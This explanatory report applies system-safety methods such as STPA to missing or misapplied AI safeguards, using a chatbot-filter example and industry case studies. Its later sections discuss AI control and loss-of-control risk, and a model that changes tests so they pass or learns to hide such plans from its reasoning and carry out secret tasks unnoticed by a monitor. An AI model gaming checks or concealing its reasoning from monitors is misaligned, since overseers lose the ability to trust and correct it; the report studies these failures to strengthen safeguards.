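# How Human Judgement Leads to Missing or Misapplied Safeguards in AI Systems

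## Hazardous states, controllers and safeguards

People limit the harm an AI system can do by deciding what to test before release, which answers to block, who must approve a risky action and when to switch the system off. Each of these measures, whether software or a rule for staff, is a safeguard. A poor decision can leave a safeguard out, set it wrongly or disable it, and the harm may come months later, to people who had no part in the decision. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers. Most of the vocabulary used here comes from their work in system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how a whole system works, including its people and managers, as well as in parts that break.

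Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the basic terms in a handbook for engineers. One of their examples, in which a driver believes that the car is in Park when it is in Reverse, illustrates all the terms. Suppose she has stopped on her driveway with the engine running and is about to get out and open the garage. A *loss* is any outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable, such as an injury, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of private data. Here the loss would be the car running over a child. A *hazardous state* is a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The car enters that state when the driver lifts her foot from the brake, whether or not a child is there. She controls the brake and the gear lever, but not who walks up the drive. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas point out that the engineers of a nuclear plant concentrate on preventing a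 release of radioactive material because they cannot control the wind.

The driver is the *controller*, meaning a person, team or device that acts on a system to keep it within safe limits. (European data-protection law uses the word differently, for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.) A *safeguard* is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or end a hazardous state. Examples include the parking brake, a chime that sounds when the door opens with the car in gear, and the driver's habit of switching off the engine before opening the door.

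These terms apply fairly easily to AI. Suppose a company gives its customer-support chatbot access to customers' accounts. The loss is a stranger reading a customer's records, and the hazardous state is that the chatbot will open any account without checking the user's identity. The system is hazardous even on days when nobody asks for another person's records and no loss occurs. The controllers are the engineers who set the chatbot's permissions, the manager who approved the launch and, further up, the board and the regulator. Each acts on the level below and depends on feedback from it.

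### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. The driver decides what to do, using the rules she has learned and her beliefs about the car. She acts by moving a lever or lifting a foot, and the car responds. She then gets feedback, perhaps from a letter on the dashboard or a slight roll backwards, and revises her beliefs before acting again. Engineers use the term *process model* for a controller's beliefs about the present state of the system and how it behaves.

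Getting out of the car is safe when it is in Park but dangerous when it is in Reverse. An *unsafe control action* is any action, or failure to act, that leads to a hazardous state in its particular context. The driver gets out because she falsely believes the car is in Park, and her reasoning from that belief is sound.

Professionals also act on mistaken beliefs about a system. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which use engine power to slow an aircraft on the ground, would deploy only after switches had registered weight on the wheels. Designers include this condition to prevent pilots from opening the reversers in the air. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots thought the reversers would deploy as usual, and with little runway left they quickly applied high engine power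 to stop sooner. This was the right choice given what they believed, but the power drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

The loop can break at other points. A sensor may fail, feedback may arrive late, or the design may provide none. Sometimes nobody carries out an order. Suppose a manager at an AI company orders a faulty model withdrawn, but one regional server keeps running it and she gets no report of this. Because she believes the model is off, she rejects an engineer's proposal to warn customers, and they go on relying on its bad answers.

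### Omitted and misapplied safeguards

A safeguard is *omitted* when people need it and have it available but do not use it, as when a driver never touches the parking brake. It is *misapplied* when people use it in the wrong place, at the wrong setting or time, or on a false assumption. For example, the driver might pull the brake only halfway, which would hold the car on flat ground but not on her sloping drive. This may be more dangerous than not using the brake, because she believes she has secured the car. Misapplied safeguards are also harder to find with a checklist than omitted ones, because they are already marked as done.

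A safeguard can rest on a false assumption that goes unnoticed until circumstances change. In another of Leveson and Thomas's cases, a car-rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The design assumed that only thieves would move a car that way. When customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, the devices worked as their makers intended and disabled the cars once the ferries sailed. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

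Designers usually provide several safeguards in case one fails. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident gets through only when the holes line up. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates can understate the risk if they tend to fail together. Suppose an AI company runs three checks on its chatbot's answers, and each misses one dangerous answer in ten. If the misses are independent, one dangerous answer in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same team built all three checks from the same examples, they will tend to miss the same answers, and the rate could be close to one in ten. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft manufacturer that had calculated that its battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to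 clear the smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered that system.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. This criticism applies more to the practice of multiplying the layers' failure probabilities than to Reason's own account. Reason traced many of the holes to decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, and one such decision can open holes in several layers at once. He called these *latent conditions*, and they can lie dormant for years before they combine with someone's error.

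Some catalogues of AI risk include failures like these. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was someone's intent, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself. Its "by mistake" pathway includes bugs, badly weighted goals and systems that resist correction by their maintainers. After deployment, it also includes misread commands and orders that a user had not thought through. Yampolskiy considers deliberate malevolent design the greater danger, and the taxonomy mostly concerns faults in the AI itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is closer to the present subject. Its "risk sources" include actions that people fail to perform, which covers missing safeguards, and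 inadequate risk management measures, which covers misapplied ones. Gipiškis and colleagues add that a measure can itself be a source of risk, as the rental firm's device was.

### Four kinds of human failure

Neither catalogue covers in much depth why a person left a safeguard out or set it wrongly. The cause matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another. Reason, a psychologist, distinguished between slips and lapses, in which people do not do what they meant to do; mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong; and violations, in which people knowingly depart from a procedure. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses much the same categories, and its *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) illustrates them with short cases from industry.

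In one accident, a chemist swapped two figures when calculating how much of an ingredient was needed to keep a reaction stable. The reaction ran with 70% of the required amount, and the explosion destroyed the plant. This was a *slip*, and there was no system for checking the calculation. An engineer configuring an AI filter could make the same kind of mistake. If the filter should block every answer with a risk score above 0.15 and the engineer types 0.51, answers that score between 0.15 and 0.51 will reach users. Further training would not help much, since the engineer already knows the right number. HSE advises designing such tasks better, so that slips are rarer and do less damage.

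A *mistaken judgement* is harder to catch, because the person believes that the action is right. HSE describes an operator who had filled a tank many times and expected the job to take about 30 minutes. He did not know that somebody had since widened the inlet pipe. When the high-level alarms sounded, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed. Kroll and colleagues give an AI example in which developers built a model to identify high-risk patients for extra care, and used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. In the United States, less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

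In a *knowing violation*, a person knows the rule and breaks it, usually to get the work done and rarely out of malice. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought work could not finish on time if everybody followed all the rules, and 80% thought the rules were mainly about assigning blame. In AI, an engineer might skip the required second review of a model update because the queue is long and the last ten reviews found no problems. If no harm follows, colleagues may come to accept the shortcut as normal, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance.

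The last kind is the *decision forced by missing resources or information*. HSE classes much of it as "situational" violations, and gives the example of a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. His employer had provided harnesses but nothing to fix them to. Saying that he broke a rule about harnesses would be accurate but explain almost nothing. Similarly, suppose a testing team needs fifteen days to examine a new AI model and gets five, with a release date already announced. The team will omit a safeguard whichever tests it drops, so the decision worth examining is the one that set the five-day limit. Kroll and colleagues see a pattern in which managers in organisations that are always in a rush make up for delays by cutting into safety margins.

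HSE warns that a single failure may fit more than one category, and that investigators often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

### Judging a decision without hindsight

The idea of "poor judgement" is open to a serious objection, because people who apply the phrase after an accident know the outcome and the person who made the decision did not. Experiments show that this knowledge distorts how people rate decisions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people the case of a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He, or in some versions his physician, decided to go ahead. The choice looks sound on these figures. Even if the age of 70 applies only to those who survive surgery, the average is 0.92 ×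 15, or 13.8 further years, against 10 without it. Participants who read that the operation had failed rated the decision worse than those who read that it had succeeded, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

That effect is called outcome bias, and it is enough to support the objection without hindsight bias, the related tendency to overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. The evidence for hindsight bias, at least in its classic form, is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two failed.

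Blaming the operator can also hide faults in the system's design. Leveson and Thomas report that pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, though pilots do not break the same pedals in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this cue, so pilots pressed harder and longer. The university could have punished the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but reproducing the dip in the software is the better fix. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about an Uber test car that struck and killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had failed to recognise the cyclist. Kroll and colleagues argue that investigators should generally assume that people were making the best judgements they could with the information they had.

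Accounts of an accident can disagree about whether a violation even took place. Reason wrote that the operators at Chernobyl wrongly broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Kroll and colleagues report that the operators insisted they had followed procedure and that the investigation found no departure from it. They point instead to badly recorded changes to the control rods and to an engineering culture that let people run the reactor in ways its designers had not intended.

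All this is a strong argument against judging decisions by their results, but it does not show that decisions cannot be judged. Latent conditions come from people's decisions, so looking behind the operator usually leads to someone else who had a choice, often with more time and power. Reason reported that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless, but he did not want to excuse everything. He thought that a safe organisation needs a shared understanding of where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy acts.

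One workable way to judge a decision is by what the person knew at the time, or could have found out at a cost proportionate to the risk. Suppose a check costs $200 of an engineer's time, and the fault it would reveal would cost $100,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the fault is present, skipping the check saves $200 but adds an average loss of $1,000, which is poor judgement even if the fault turns out to be absent. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average loss is $10, and skipping the check is reasonable even if the fault turns out to be present.

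British hospitals already use something similar. NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced a decision tree that an earlier agency had based on Reason's work. NHS England's *Being fair tool* now sets out the questions to ask when an incident review raises concerns about one person's conduct. Reviewers consider whether colleagues with comparable experience would have acted the same way in similar circumstances, and whether there was an agreed, workable protocol. If colleagues would have done the same, or no workable protocol existed, the reviewers return to examining the system, unless they suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

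By this standard, the driver on her driveway judged poorly, since a glance at the dashboard takes a second. The tank operator was also partly at fault, because the alarms gave him a reason to go and look. Whoever widened the pipe without telling him was more at fault, because sending a message would have taken even less effort. The developers of the patient model are harder to judge. Comparing illness with spending for Black and white patients would have taken modest work if they had records of both, but it would have required a research project if they had only the spending records.

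Hindsight can still bias the judgement that someone "could have checked". After an accident, one check stands out from the hundreds that nobody made, so investigators have to estimate its worth from what the risk looked like beforehand, which is much easier if somebody wrote it down. Comparing the person with colleagues also falls short when a whole profession has picked up a bad habit, because the person passes if every colleague would have done the same. Investigators should then examine the decision of the managers who knew about the habit, or could easily have found out, and let it continue.

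## Finding the decisions that can defeat a safeguard

Judging a decision fairly is easier when somebody wrote down beforehand what could go wrong and who could prevent it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for producing that record. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the decisions, by people or machines, that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps and advise starting before the design is settled, because correcting a flaw then costs much less than rebuilding a finished system.

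One small decision can illustrate the method. Suppose a company runs a public chatbot, and a few users ask it for dangerous help, such as how to make a poison. A filter scores each request for risk and flags those that score above a threshold. Staff read flagged requests and block the dangerous ones. The chatbot answers everything else, including flagged requests that nobody has had time to read. The company's safety lead chooses the threshold, and a lower one makes the filter stricter.

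### From losses to unsafe actions

The analysts first name the losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Here the main loss is that somebody is injured with the chatbot's help, and the hazardous state is that the chatbot answers dangerous requests. A lesser loss is that customers leave because the chatbot does not answer ordinary questions. Leveson and Thomas recommend describing hazardous states at the level of the whole system and listing about seven to ten at most. "The filter breaks" would not belong on the list because it is only one possible cause, and analysts who start there can easily overlook cases where the filter works and people still get hurt. The analysts then turn each hazardous state into a constraint, such as "the chatbot must not answer dangerous requests", and specify what must happen if the constraint is broken.

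Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. They put controllers with more authority nearer the top, with arrows running down for commands and up for feedback. At this company, managers decide how many reviewers to employ, the safety lead sets the threshold, and the reviewers block or release what the filter flags. The safety lead receives the filter's test results and a daily count of blocked requests as feedback. The diagram is useful partly because it exposes missing arrows. In this one, the safety lead gets no feedback on how many flagged requests went unread.

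In the third step, the analysts check each command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brakes may fail to engage on landing, or engage during take-off, when the aircraft needs to gain speed. They may engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Leveson and Thomas hold that these four types cover every possible case. If a command has an amount, as braking or setting a filter threshold does, giving it wrongly includes making the amount too high or too low.

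| Way of being unsafe | Example for the safety lead's threshold |
|---|---|
| Not given | She sets no threshold for a newly added language, so the filter flags nothing in it |
| Given wrongly | She sets a threshold that flags far more requests than staff can read, while unread requests go through |
| Wrong time or order | She adjusts the threshold a month after a more capable model has gone live |
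| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She keeps an emergency setting, chosen for one bad week, for the rest of the year |

Each entry has to include the context that makes the action unsafe. "She sets a strict threshold" would be useless by itself, since a strict threshold is often right. The context must also describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes, because the analysts deal with mistaken beliefs in the last step. They should not delete an entry because they expect another safeguard to catch the problem, since STPA is a worst-case method and that safeguard may fail.

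### A stricter filter that stops less

The second entry in the table can happen even though a stricter filter flags more dangerous requests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The strict setting flags 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The looser setting flags 80% and 0.2%. Staff can read 2,000 flagged requests a day, chosen at random, and they recognise every dangerous request they read.

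Under the strict setting, the filter flags 950 dangerous requests (0.95 × 1,000) and 19,980 harmless ones (0.02 × 999,000), or 20,930 in all. Staff can read 2,000 of these (9.6%), so they stop about 91 dangerous requests (950 × 2,000 ÷ 20,930). The chatbot answers the other 909.

| Per day | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,980 | 1,998 |
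| All requests flagged | 20,930 | 2,798 |
| Share that staff can read | 9.6% | 71.5% |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 91 | 572 |
| Dangerous requests answered | 909 | 428 |

The looser setting stops about six times as many dangerous requests, because the strict one flags so many harmless requests that staff rarely reach the dangerous ones. By the earlier definitions, the strict filter is a misapplied safeguard, although anyone comparing the two settings on the filter's detection rate alone would choose it.

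The result depends on two other decisions, which different people may have made. One is to let flagged requests through if nobody has read them. If the chatbot held them back instead, the strict setting would stop all 950 dangerous requests it flagged, but it would also withhold answers to about 18,000 harmless requests a day. The other is to pick requests for review at random. If staff read the highest-scoring requests first, they would read the same 2,000 under either setting, so the strict one would do no worse. Hiring more reviewers would also work in principle, but staff would have to read more than about 17,600 requests a day for the strict setting to stop more dangerous requests than the looser one.

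### Why a careful person would choose it

In the fourth step, the analysts work out why a controller might take each unsafe action, and they call each explanation a *loss scenario*. For the strict threshold, the most likely scenario is a mistaken process model. The safety lead may believe that staff read everything the filter flags, and she may once have been right. Suppose she chose the setting during a trial with 50,000 requests a day, 50 of them dangerous. The strict filter flagged about 1,050 requests, and staff read them all and stopped 47 or 48 of the dangerous ones. The looser setting would have stopped 40. If the staff and the proportion of dangerous requests stay the same, the looser setting stops more dangerous requests once traffic passes about 113,000 requests a day. This happens without any change to the strict filter or its 95% detection rate.

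Leveson and Thomas list other sources of unsafe actions, and each suggests a different remedy. The safety lead's decision rule may be at fault, for example if she tightens the filter whenever she is in doubt. A written limit that ties the threshold to the number of requests staff can read could help. She may instead be obeying an unsafe order from a manager who wants the strictest setting after a bad news story, and then training her would not help. Or one server may keep the old setting after she loosens the filter. If the cause is her outdated belief, the simplest remedy is to give her a daily count of unread requests, the arrow missing from the diagram.

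### Trying the method on real AI systems

Filter thresholds also came up in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which applied STPA to three uses of AI. A Dutch hospital was developing a statistical model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. Researchers in Canada were developing software that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a person with diabetes. In the third case, artists used image generators to draft storyboards for videos. Rismani led the analyses and had much more information for some than for others. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and conversations with two of the developers, and the insulin analysis on regular meetings with two researchers over several months. For the image generators, the team interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen participants, including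 artists and developers.

The analysts divided each case into three stages, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it. For the image generators, they found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its filters and 9 in an artist's use of it. Across the three cases, the most common unsafe actions were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump delivering too little insulin. Others came from poor coordination between teams. The rest came from poor design decisions or misuse, which are closest to this report's subject.

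One such decision was to choose a filter threshold that lets harmful prompts or images through. Rismani and colleagues traced this to developers who reuse an old threshold, perhaps tuned for a different product, because they lack time, do not know who is responsible for the setting or do not know how to change it. The safety lead made a similar mistake, but in that case the traffic had changed rather than the product. In the sepsis case, the data team could select measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected an infection. A model trained on them might score well in tests but be nearly useless on the ward, where it is meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything. In the insulin case, a developer could reward the software for lowering blood sugar quickly, even when this harms the patient's long-term health.

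These are mistaken judgements, whereas the coordination failures look more like decisions forced by a lack of time. In one scenario, the team responsible for safety requirements has too many reviews to do and delivers new filters late, so the product team launches with outdated ones.

Rismani and colleagues also show why checking each part separately can miss a problem. An audit of the sepsis model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misread an imperfect alarm. They conclude that the steps of STPA work for AI with some adaptation, which they explain in a guideline called PHASE. In it, they tell analysts to consider losses such as discrimination and invasion of privacy as well as physical injury. They also direct analysts to a cause they saw repeatedly in AI: retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does faster than people revise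 the safeguards.

The study is good evidence that people can carry out STPA on AI systems and get specific, plausible results, but much weaker evidence that the results are right. One person led each analysis and then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Nobody followed the systems to see whether the predicted unsafe actions happened, and the sepsis model and the insulin software were both still at the research stage.

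### Safeguards that no longer match the model

The more recent *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the problem of systems outgrowing their safeguards. It examines a generic AI developer that lets its own AI agent write and run code inside the company. This developer is a composite based on developers' public documents, laws and research on controlling AI, so the findings do not describe any particular firm. The company has substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring of the agent and human review of its code, and the paper looks for ways in which the company could still lose control.

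They named six losses and eight hazardous states. One of these states, H-4, is that "safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model." Under the corresponding constraints, the company must always keep its safeguards at or above the level that the model's actual abilities require. If they fall behind, it must notice, and then either strengthen them or limit the model to work that the existing safeguards can cover. If harm has already occurred, it must halt the model, examine everything the model did while the safeguards fell short, and repair the damage. It must not restart the model until it has tested the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown.

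Some of the unsafe control actions that lead to this state are familiar workplace mistakes. For example, an engineer might not withdraw permissions the agent no longer needs. The safety team might shut the agent down only after it has produced something harmful, perhaps because a warning sat in a queue or approval took too long. Carlucci and colleagues also list excessive trust in a system that has worked well so far, and the normalisation of deviance.

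A mismatch can also develop without any single bad decision. The study used a companion technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work when nothing has failed. In one pattern, the company replaces its model with a better one, and the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the previous model. In another, the change takes months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions one at a time and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, so several safeguards weaken together. Multiplying their separate failure rates is most misleading in this situation.

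The chatbot company could run into the same trouble after an upgrade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it uses the looser setting and stops 572 of 1,000 dangerous requests a day, or 57%. Another 500 daily requests, about chemistry, are harmless because the old model answers them too vaguely to help a poisoner. The new model answers them well, which makes them dangerous, but the filter scores them as before and flags about one of them. Staff now stop about 573 of 1,500 dangerous requests, or 38%. The filter still flags 2,798 requests a day and the reviewers are as busy as before, so the safety lead sees nothing unusual. To find the mismatch, somebody would have to test the new model's answers to requests that the filter lets through.

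Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions, which show how a company intends to operate and can differ from what its staff do. They acknowledge that they have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They offer a list of things for a developer to check against its own records. Somebody must also have the authority to act on the results, and they found that public documents often do not identify that person.

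### Fault trees, failure modes and hazard lists

Engineers had ways of finding hazards long before STPA. In a *fault tree*, they start from an unwanted event, such as a tank exploding, and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how likely each failure is, they can calculate the probability of the event. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they go through a system's parts one at a time and write down how each could fail and what would happen as a result.

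Both methods work well for accidents caused by broken parts, but are less suited to accidents in which every part does its job. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was meant to switch off its descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but it was not in the software's requirements, possibly because the software was not supposed to be running then. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the processor's workload. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

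AI makes this weakness more serious. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that the older methods suit systems that behave predictably and do not learn or develop new abilities. Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees and FMEA but decided against using either. Fault trees assume that an identifiable event starts the trouble, but there may be no such event when a company gradually loses control of its AI. FMEA is less suited to risks that come from interactions between parts.

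In the chatbot filter example, the difference seems smaller than this makes it sound. An analyst using FMEA would probably list the filter crashing or misreading a request, and the strict setting would do well on both counts. But somebody drawing a fault tree could include a branch for "flagged, but nobody read it". The tree would then correctly show that the chatbot answers 91% of dangerous requests, because 5% escape the filter and a further 86% are flagged but go unread. STPA alone would not have produced that figure, which takes simple arithmetic. But it makes the analyst more likely to think of the branch, because it requires her to examine the threshold as a decision and to look at what feedback the safety lead receives.

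Leveson and Thomas go further, reporting that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, with less time and money. In some comparisons, analysts studied systems that had already had an accident they weren't told about, and only those using STPA found the cause. That is a fairly demanding test, but the claim comes from the method's own developers, and their handbook gives no figures for it. Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on image generators and also preferred STPA, for its more structured approach and its attention to how a company organises its work. Other engineers use STPA alongside the older methods. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), for example, describes it as a complement to them.

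An alternative that takes less work is to start from an existing list of hazards. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists 24, compiled from published research. It classifies 11 as technical, such as incorrect labels in the training data, and 3 as also involving social values, such as privacy. The other 10 are "procedural", meaning they come from what people do during development. These include poor model design choices, giving a system too much autonomy, and using test data for training, which invalidates the test results.

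Schnitzer and colleagues say that procedural hazards are hard to measure, so they suggest that developers write down the reasons for their decisions and that a second person check them. They demonstrated the approach on software for detecting faults in power grids by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours. The demonstration simulated the process on four of the hazards, only one of them procedural, so it is little evidence of how well writing down reasons works. Written reasons might still have helped the safety lead. If she had written "strict setting, because staff read everything that is flagged", a colleague could have checked that against the day's figures.

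A list is quick to use and can remind a team of problems it would otherwise miss. But an entry such as "poor model design choices" is so vague that a team can easily decide it does not apply to them. STPA takes longer because the analysts have to say who might make the poor choice and in what circumstances. A team could sensibly use a list for ideas when naming the hazardous states and unsafe actions in STPA.

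### Limits of the method

Two competent teams can analyse the same system and reach different results. Analysts decide which losses count, where the system ends and who qualifies as a controller, and anything they leave out at these steps stays missing from the rest of the analysis. If the analysts of the chatbot had left out the managers who set the reviewing budget, they would never have considered the budget as a cause. Carlucci and colleagues regard such differences as normal for methods of this kind, and see STPA's advantage as recording the analysts' choices so that others can challenge them. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. They add that STPA represents every relationship as one of command and feedback, which poorly describes colleagues who make decisions together.

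STPA's results are also qualitative, listing what could go wrong but not how often. Analysts can rank the entries by how serious the resulting loss would be, but that ranking doesn't distinguish a rare problem from a daily one. For example, the table of the safety lead's possible errors doesn't show that the overly strict threshold lets through hundreds of extra dangerous requests a day. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings at all, because the necessary data are not public and made-up probabilities would give a false impression of precision.

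Long lists are also a practical difficulty. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate possible causes for the unsafe control actions in their analysis. Even a simple diagram with three controllers led to about 250 causes, which they grouped into 35 types using a second instance of the model. They caution that using the model may have skewed which causes they considered. A company that did the same but had time to address only ten causes would need some other way to choose them.

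*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to software that learns by trial and error, notes that the usual steps correspond clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. An analyst can ask a pilot what she believed about the brakes, or read the rules in a braking computer, but has no equally simple way to find out what a neural network has learned. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their STPA-based framework could be applied to AI far more capable than today's, and that there can be no evidence on this yet.

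The most important gap is in the evidence that STPA prevents accidents. The best result from the technology industry comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its online services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate was made after the incidents, so hindsight may have biased it. It also concerned service failures, not harm caused by an AI model. None of the AI studies described here compared accident rates between organisations that used STPA and those that did not.

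A company deciding whether to use the method has to weigh that uncertainty against the time and money it takes. Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours applying the steps to each stage of the image-generator case, not counting interviews. For a chatbot that gets a million requests a day, a few days of analysis would be worth it if there were even a modest chance of finding one badly set threshold. The company will spend more afterwards on the reviewers, tests or delays that the analysis shows it needs.

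## Putting safeguards in place correctly in training, testing and updates

An analysis like STPA can identify the safeguards a company needs, but somebody still has to install them. In 2025 and 2026, several AI developers relied on safeguards that did not work as their staff believed. Anthropic thought it was hiding its models' written reasoning from the software that scored them in training. Four developers thought a contractor was testing their models offline. xAI required a review before anyone changed its chatbot's instructions, but somebody changed them without one. In all three cases, a fairly easy check would probably have exposed the fault much earlier.

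### Hiding a model's reasoning from its scorer

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and code or a second model scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is an *episode*, and a task together with its scoring code is an *environment*. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful.

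Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries not to score a model's written reasoning during training. Suppose a model writes "I can't fix this bug, so I'll change the test to make it pass", and then does so. A scorer that sees the sentence will probably give a low score. The model could then score better either by not cheating or by cheating without writing it down. Over many episodes, training could teach the model to leave such plans out of its reasoning, which would then no longer be good evidence of what it is doing.

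According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found it by early April 2026. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations and said that messy code had built up over time (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

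Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier exposures of a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood, an AI safety research group, attributes the exposure in Claude Opus 4 to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure at all. The other, in Opus 4.6, came from a separate technical error and affected less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing that error, and that the repetition shows Anthropic's processes are not good enough for the more dangerous models it expects to build.

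The argument is strong because Anthropic had already reported the smaller error in the document it published with Opus 4.6. It knew this kind of failure could happen, yet a second, independent case in the same model remained undetected. The first error could have been bad luck, but somebody should then have searched every environment for others like it. Redwood speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. This fits fairly well with Anthropic's later account that staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

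Redwood estimates that auditing 100 random samples of what the scorer received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The auditor would have to know to look for exposed reasoning, and the sample would have to include office work and the other affected tasks. The same audit would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier, rarer error, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required auditing about 30,000 episodes. Redwood therefore suggests concentrating some audits on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

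Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses by outsiders who already knew which check would have worked. Hindsight is less of a problem here, though, because the earlier error had already shown Anthropic what to look for.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the training error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it. In one test, a model has to carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing. When the written reasoning was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models, but this does not show that the training error caused the increase. Overall, Anthropic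 believes that the errors it found in developing the model posed no significant safety risk at this level of ability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

The error may have had little effect. If the scoring code for an office task checks only whether the finished spreadsheet is correct, the reasoning cannot change the score. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which judge the overall quality of an answer and could easily have given a lower score when the reasoning stated a plan to cheat. Redwood also says that Anthropic relies little on written reasoning in its safety case, so Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of how carefully the company works on its main safeguards.

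As a remedy, in April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, set a common specification for them, and required staff to re-certify every repaired environment before using it again. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments for various faults. Even so, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

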